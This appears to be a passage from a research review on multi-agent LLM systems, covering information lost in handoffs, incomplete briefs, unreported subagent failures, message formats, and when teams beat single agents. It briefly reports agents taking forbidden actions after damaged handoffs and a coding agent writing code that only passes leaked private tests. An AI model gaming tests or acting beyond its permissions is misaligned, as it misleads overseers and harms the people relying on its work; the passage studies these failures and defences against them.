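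Liu picked these games because the loss was large, which tends to exaggerate the loss. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points, and writing the notes from the full record recovered 0.39 points, about 61% of the loss. All six models in the study lost points in the relay. For most of them, a chain of eight agents scored about the same as a single agent after four attempts.

The notes suggest why. A fact that was right in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The relay rarely reached new conclusions because many rules become visible only when an agent compares several attempts. Once a note leaves out an odd detail, the next agent can't compare that detail with its own attempt. On the 13 games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts, the relay lost almost nothing (0.03 points).

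Telling the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not improve a 300-character note, which scored 1.57 compared with 1.65 for an ordinary one. Increasing the length to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for raw observations.

These games are small and artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real work, but the mechanism could. Suppose four agents work in sequence for the purchasing team, each handling one wrong delivery and leaving the next agent a note like "wrong part, replaced". If all four deliveries came from the same warehouse, only an agent with the original delivery slips could notice.

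### Briefs that leave out what a subagent needs

Orchestrators also have trouble deciding what to tell whom. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 33 models a list of roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information. The models had to either decide which role needed which pieces or write each role's prompt. A response passed only if every role got exactly what it needed. On average, 17.2% of responses passed. GPT-5.5 did best by far, at 62.0%.

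Models often left out background that several roles needed. Depending on the team's layout, they omitted it for 17 to 45% of reviewing roles, much as the purchasing team's reviewer never received the $100 rule. They also shared too much, misplacing an average of 2.2 pieces of information per response when assigning them to roles. This can do harm when, for example, a coding agent receives the private tests meant for its reviewer and writes code that only passes those tests.

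The pass mark is strict, since one misplaced piece fails the whole response. The researchers decided themselves what each role needs. They didn't run the subagents, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many of these mistakes would have ruined the work.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe one such omission in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which a model builds an agent for a business, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. An orchestrator interviews the customer and delegates the programming to a subagent, which receives only the orchestrator's written instructions. The orchestrator's prompt specifies that documents will arrive in a field called "file_data". In one build, the orchestrator, running Claude Opus 4.8, described the attached files but left out the field's name. The subagent wrote a program that looked for "content", "data" or "b64" instead, so the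 finished agent never read the contracts it was supposed to check.

This happened in 29 of 292 builds, including 24 of the 42 builds for the contract-checking task. In that task, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. The loss can't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost the name more often and would probably have scored lower anyway. In 18 builds each, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it four times, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it eight times. The count covers only a field name that a program can search for. Srivastava and colleagues expect that orchestrators also lose rules and customers' answers, which are much harder to count.

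### Failures that go unreported

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in both directions with simple questions, such as the release years of five books. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator had to send each question to a subagent running the same model. For facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements were right 77% of the time. For newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the orchestrator with its subagent 66%.

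Some errors began in the brief that the orchestrator wrote for its subagent. In one case, a user asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, but GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked its subagent when Lord Huron released the song of that name. The subagent correctly answered 2015. The orchestrator's guesses from memory helped with older books but were usually wrong for new ones.

Other errors came from what the subagents left out of their reports. When a website blocked access to a page, a single agent got the answer right about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate and 52% for teams that could choose. A single agent receives the error message and can try another source, but an orchestrator may get no report of the problem. In one case, the orchestrator kept sending subagents back to the same blocked site. The three groups may not have met blocked pages on the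 same questions, so part of the gap may have other causes.

Orchestrators also sometimes challenged correct answers. One received the correct year for a novel, 2016, but concluded from memory, "Subagent is wrong." Such challenges affected at most 0.3% of correct answers. More often, orchestrators delegated the same question again after a correct answer, which happened 6.4% of the time for older facts and 8.8% for newer ones. This mostly wastes calls. Orchestrators might ask again less often if reports included their sources.

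Telling subagents to report blocked pages had mixed effects. On questions about economic growth, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when the orchestrator had to delegate, still far below a single agent's 89%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. The four models in this study are all from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs and reports.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it protects against | Cost |
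|---|---|---|
| Pass the original wording | softened or altered rules | longer messages, and the sender still has to pick the right sentences |
| Use fields for rules and approvals | missing parts, such as who must approve | design work, more refusals, and undue trust in wrong entries |
| Give access to the source record | losses in any earlier message | more text to store and read, and wider exposure of confidential facts |
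| Let the receiver ask | gaps that the receiver notices | extra calls and delay |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared several message formats. An orchestrator read a request with two binding requirements and passed them on, and other agents then chose settings. In the strictest format, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a version that a program could check. The program rejected any quote that wasn't in the request, tested the final decision against every rule, and blocked the decision if it still broke one after a second try. With the small model Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the results were:

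| Format | Met all requirements | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Quotes with rules checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |

The checks mostly turned bad decisions into no decision, and used 22% more tokens than structured fields alone. The remaining violations came from the orchestrator's list, which captured only 85% of the requirements. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no decision broke a requirement. Fields alone had a clear advantage over free text only when another agent shortened the message to 120 words. Violations then rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with fields.

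A stronger model may gain nothing from the strict format. With gpt-oss-20b, 2.8% of runs using structured fields had a violation, compared with 11.1% of runs using a digitally signed version of the quote format.

The fields in a handoff help only if their content is right. Wang and colleagues added a list of who may receive each fact, and leaks fell to 0 of 48 with both main models. When they corrupted the list, 44 of 48 runs leaked, as many as with no restriction. In the blocker experiment, Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs one field at a time. Without repair, 81.2% led to a forbidden action. Adding only an explicit instruction to stop reduced this to zero, but adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. The orchestrator's message to the buyer should therefore include "do not order yet", not just the fact that purchases above $100 need approval.

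The quality of the message matters less when the source record is available. One defence in *MasDrift* checks every action against the user's original request just before the agent carries it out. This reduced forbidden actions with every model configuration and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The researchers also tried passing along a policy that each agent could narrow but not widen, which blocked so much legitimate work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes a related design in which a program limits each agent to the permissions it received, so an agent fixing a login bug could change files only in the login folder.

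The agent that writes the summary can also use the record. Liu recommends storing the record outside the context and giving it to whoever writes the next note, so the receiver's context stays short. A file may be enough for exact details, and Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the programming subagent the interface specification directly. Giving every agent the complete record would cancel the savings that made delegation attractive and expose secrets such as the purchasing team's price ceiling.

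Asking works well when the receiver knows what it needs, as with the agent that looked up an error code in a colleague's manual. A prompt can also require the receiver to ask. When Sun and colleagues told executors to request human approval, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, although the handoffs were as damaged as before. But approval was missing in every task, so an executor that always asked would have scored perfectly. The experiment can't show how often such an agent would interrupt people needlessly. Without a prompt like this, the buyer would have to notice the gap itself, and nothing in "Order 20 eight-pin connectors, $140" indicates that anything is missing.

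## When several agents do better than one

Every handoff can lose information, so a team needs some advantage that outweighs the loss. One mathematical argument shows that a team can have no such advantage over a single agent with the same information, but only under premises that real agents often don't meet.

### The argument that one agent is enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out the argument using three quantities. $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is the full context available to a single agent (including its own earlier reasoning), and $M$ is the set of messages that the agents in a team pass on. The team computes its messages from the context, possibly with some random choices, so $M = g(C)$. A standard result called the data processing inequality then applies:

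$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text can preserve or discard its information about the answer, but can't add to it.

The best possible reader of $C$ therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of $M$. A single agent with $C$ could write the same messages as the team, then apply whatever method the team's last agent uses to get an answer from them. Its error rate would be the same, and it might also have a better method available.

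The argument holds only if a single agent can receive all of $C$, the messages contain only information derived from $C$, and the agent uses $C$ as well as an ideal reader would. The inequality also assumes that the ideal reader has unlimited computation, so Tran and Kiela compared real agents and teams under the same limit on reasoning.

### Equal-budget experiments

The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and answering them requires linking several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each single agent and each team had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

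In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, one agent worked on each step in turn, and another agent assembled the answer. In the debate team, two agents answered and criticised each other before a judge chose. The role-based team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. The ensemble had several agents answer independently, and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four models and two collections:

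| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but at 10,000 tokens three of the team designs were within a point of it. The sequential team, which depends most on passing results from one agent to the next, was still clearly behind. A fifth design, which solved parts of the question in parallel, was also clearly behind at 39.9%.

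The single agent and the ensemble had the same cap on thinking tokens but used different amounts. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a cap of 10,000, the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble 5,571, yet both were right 26.3% of the time.

Debate among agents beat a single agent at every token budget with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The single agent reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela prompted it to consider several interpretations before answering, so much of debate's gain there may have come from extra thinking.

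The setup of these experiments suits a single agent well. The agents had no tools, and their prompts contained a question but no long documents, so context rot could do little harm. The results are good evidence against splitting a short question among several agents, but they don't show what happens after hours of work.

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when an agent can't use its context well. They garbled the model's own reasoning before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never put the team ahead. The result at 70% confirms that the third premise matters, though randomly garbled text isn't much like a working agent's long history.

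### When one agent can't have all the facts

The clearest case in which one agent can't receive everything is when the material is larger than its context window. Other cases are when different agents work for different people, or when a rule forbids sharing. For example, a single agent that knew the purchasing team's $150 limit and also wrote to the supplier could leak that limit.

Dividing facts among agents has no benefit in itself. On HiddenBench, single agents with all the facts were right far more often than groups that had to pool them. A team has an advantage only when the single agent lacks some of those facts.

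The inequality doesn't cover messages that contain information from outside the original context, such as a search result or a new photograph. But a single agent with the same tools could have run the same search, so the gain comes from the search rather than from having several agents, unless only one member of the team has access to it.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

A long context may be available to one agent but still too long for it to use well. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, built a model to estimate when that makes splitting worthwhile. A task has $L$ steps and succeeds only if every step does. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, its cost is

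$$g = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

These costs add up over the steps, and a task with total cost $G$ succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$. The cost of a step depends on how much text is in the agent's context. A single agent starts with $c_0$ tokens and gains $k$ tokens at every step, so its total cost is

$$G_{\text{one}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt)$$

Alternatively, a new agent can take over after every step, starting from a note of $s$ tokens. Its context stays short, but each handoff adds a cost $h$ for what the note fails to convey:

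$$G_{\text{split}} = g(c_0+k) + (L-1)\big[g(c_0+s+k) + h\big]$$

The extra cost of working in a long context is the attention tax, and $h$ is the handoff tax. Splitting pays when $G_{\text{split}}$ is smaller than $G_{\text{one}}$. If each extra token in the context raises the cost of a step by the same amount $\lambda$, this happens when

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

If an agent uses a long context as well as a short one, splitting the work among several agents never helps. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion from the same premise.

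Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step costs 0.01 plus another 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens that notes and steps, including the current step, have added to the context. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, a note is 500 tokens long, and the handoff tax is 0.02. The single agent's first step then costs 0.02, its second 0.03 and its tenth 0.11. After the first step, each step by a new agent costs 0.025 plus the handoff tax, or 0.045. The formula puts the break-even point at $2(0.02+0.005)/0.01$, or five steps. The chances of success are:

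| Steps | One agent | New agent after every step | New agent after every two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.4% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 41.7% | 46.3% |

On long tasks, starting a new agent every two steps works best because it keeps contexts short with half as many handoffs as starting one every step. For long tasks in general, the model's best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is 2 here. Larger handoff penalties favour fewer agents, and faster context growth favours more.

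The model simplifies by assuming that steps fail independently and by using one number for everything a note can lose. But a note that omits a rule like the purchasing team's $100 limit might cause no loss for forty steps and then a very large one.

### A test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight language model, on invented ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. An agent had to update a running balance at each transaction. Some transactions referred to an earlier one by number, for example to reverse a deposit made up to twelve steps before, so the agent needed the earlier amount. Either one agent worked through the whole ledger in a growing conversation, or a new agent took over every five transactions with a note from the previous agent.

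To make predictions, the researchers measured how often single agents failed at different context lengths and how much harm a handoff did in separate trials. The table shows how many of the 100 ledgers were right in everything except percentage fees. The fees are left out because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
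|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The team also got the final balance exactly right more often than the single agent, on 64, 18 and 10 ledgers compared with 49, 4 and 0. At 100 transactions, both generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent processed ten times as much input.

The predictions were good, but they don't confirm the model's break-even point of 10 transactions, because the shortest ledger had 20. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after the runs were complete. The handoff tax was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment can't show that these handoffs lost anything.

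A low handoff tax is unsurprising in this test because the researchers knew what information later steps would need. They told each agent to include in its note the balance, every open hold (money set aside for later release) and the last twelve transactions, which covers everything a later transaction could refer to. Most teams don't have such a list. The experiment also tests the effect of context length more than the effect of using several agents. A single agent that compacted its history into the same kind of note every five transactions would count as a split system in the model, and Anchan and Sen call the second agent "incidental" in a related case.

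Another of their tests gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text. Wrong answers stayed at around 5%, but an instruction at the top of the context asked for the answer on a line in a set format, and the share of replies without that line rose from 0 to 25.5%. There is therefore a large attention tax to avoid, but only if a missing answer line counts as failure. This fits the evidence that agents lose standing instructions more easily than the ability to do the task.

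### More computation and more attempts

A team may also do better than one agent because it uses more computation. One agent can think for longer, but its accuracy eventually levels off, as it did in Tran and Kiela's experiments. Another way to use more computation is to have several agents answer separately and vote.

How much voting helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. In Anchan and Sen's simplest case, all the agents share one outcome with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. If each agent is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, a large vote removes the independent errors and leaves an error rate of

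$$\rho\varepsilon$$

For example, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time, and the agents are all right or all wrong together in a quarter of cases, voting can't bring the error rate below 5%, however many agents there are. Voting would then beat a single agent whose error rate levels off at 8% however long it thinks, but not one whose error rate falls to 3%.

When a program can check answers, the team needs only one correct attempt rather than a majority. If each of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 1/1{,}000$, at least one success in 10,000 attempts is almost certain.

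OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that very large teams can succeed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer checked the proof. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for one agent, so the team saved time.

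It is harder to tell how much the agents gained from working together. The model's ability, the amount of computation, the number of attempts and the exchange of results could all have contributed. To isolate the effect of working together, OpenAI would have to compare the team with a single agent and with 10,000 agents that never exchange messages, using the same model and amount of computation in each case.

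Voting can also be combined with very short subtasks. Anchan and Sen describe MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues used to solve a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Agents voted on each move, and the program passed on the complete position of the discs. Even with a handoff tax of 0.00001, the chance of finishing would have been at most $e^{-10}$, or less than 0.01%. The method works because the position is short and contains everything the next agent needs, whereas a user's half-finished project rarely has such a compact description.

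### Cognition and Anthropic

The best-known dispute about teams of agents began in June 2025, when Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes its two principles: agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and actions carry implicit decisions that may conflict. One coding agent might store dates as text while another writes code that expects numbers, though nobody told either to do so.

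In a later talk, reported in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan pointed out that even a shared history doesn't prevent conflicts between agents working at the same time, because neither has the other's latest decisions. His post recommended having a single agent work through the task in order, with another model compressing the agent's history when it gets too long. This avoids conflicts between agents, but compaction still loses information.

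Anthropic argued the opposite in the same month in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. In its research product, a lead agent sends subagents to search for different things in parallel. For example, a request to identify the board members of many companies divides easily into separate searches. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that Claude Opus 4 leading Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in internal tests.

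This wasn't an equal-budget comparison. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as a single agent would. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a browsing test, so the extra tokens may account for much of the gain. They can still be worth paying for, particularly if a single agent wouldn't have used them well.

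The two companies were also describing different work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that Anthropic's research agents don't change anything the others depend on, while coding agents can edit the same project and interfere with each other. For example, agents may conflict when they rewrite the same file, but not when they only read the same page.

Cognition has since adopted teams in some cases. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a coordinator that gives parts of a large task to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. The stated reason is that in a long session "context accumulates, focus degrades", which is also the reason in Anchan and Sen's model. The coordinator can read the other agents' full histories as well as their reports.

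Yan revised his position in "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working" (April 2026; date and title from Cognition, 2026). Cognition's blog summarises the new view as "a narrower class works", meaning systems in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Cognition's parallel Devins seem to stretch this rule, since each can change code and the coordinator then has to resolve the conflicts. Those conflicts stay manageable in the suggested tasks, such as replacing an icon library in independent batches.

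ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes a setup reported by Yan, in which one Devin writes code and another reviews it without receiving the first one's history. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. This setup reverses the advice to share everything, and Cognition attributes its success partly to the reviewer's short context. But the figures don't include a comparison with a reviewer that has the full history, or with the first agent checking its own work again.

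A reviewer without the history also can't know what the user asked for, so the coding agent has to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Cognition has not worked out how one agent can report a discovery that should change the other agents' work, and it dismisses networks of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction".

Anthropic also recommends teams only for some tasks. According to the blog gu-log, a later Anthropic guide names three cases: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when the work can run in parallel, or when parts of it need specialised agents.

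### How teams fail

*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures using records of agents' runs. According to Tran and Kiela's summary of the paper, coordination can make agents drift from the task or lose information, and flawed evaluation can make a team look better than it is.

Tran and Kiela's experiments suggest how often the first two happen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In the 124 cases, the team's reasoning covered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's, which may have led it away from the question. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The wider search also explains some of the team's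 successes. In the 72 cases that only the team got right, the answer appeared in the team's reasoning 41.7% of the time and in the single agent's 12.5%.

Whether a team of agents does better than one depends heavily on the type of task. ZURB's *Five agents is not a strategy* describes a Google Research test of 180 agent setups. Every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks whose steps had to happen in order, but teams did up to 81% better on tasks that could run in parallel. A formula the researchers fitted to such results explained only 37% of the variation on new cases, according to Anchan and Sen, so it is still hard to predict whether a particular team will help.

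The quality of the design matters too. Anchan and Sen report results by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who tested six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents. On reasoning tests, a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer beat these teams in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the teams were in effect doing the same thing.

An expert-designed team of agents did much better on a task with long price tables and several investors. Separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, and ordinary code coordinated them. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, and the cost rose only from $478 to $555. GPT-4o's score barely changed with the same design, from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it made too many mistakes even on the short pieces.
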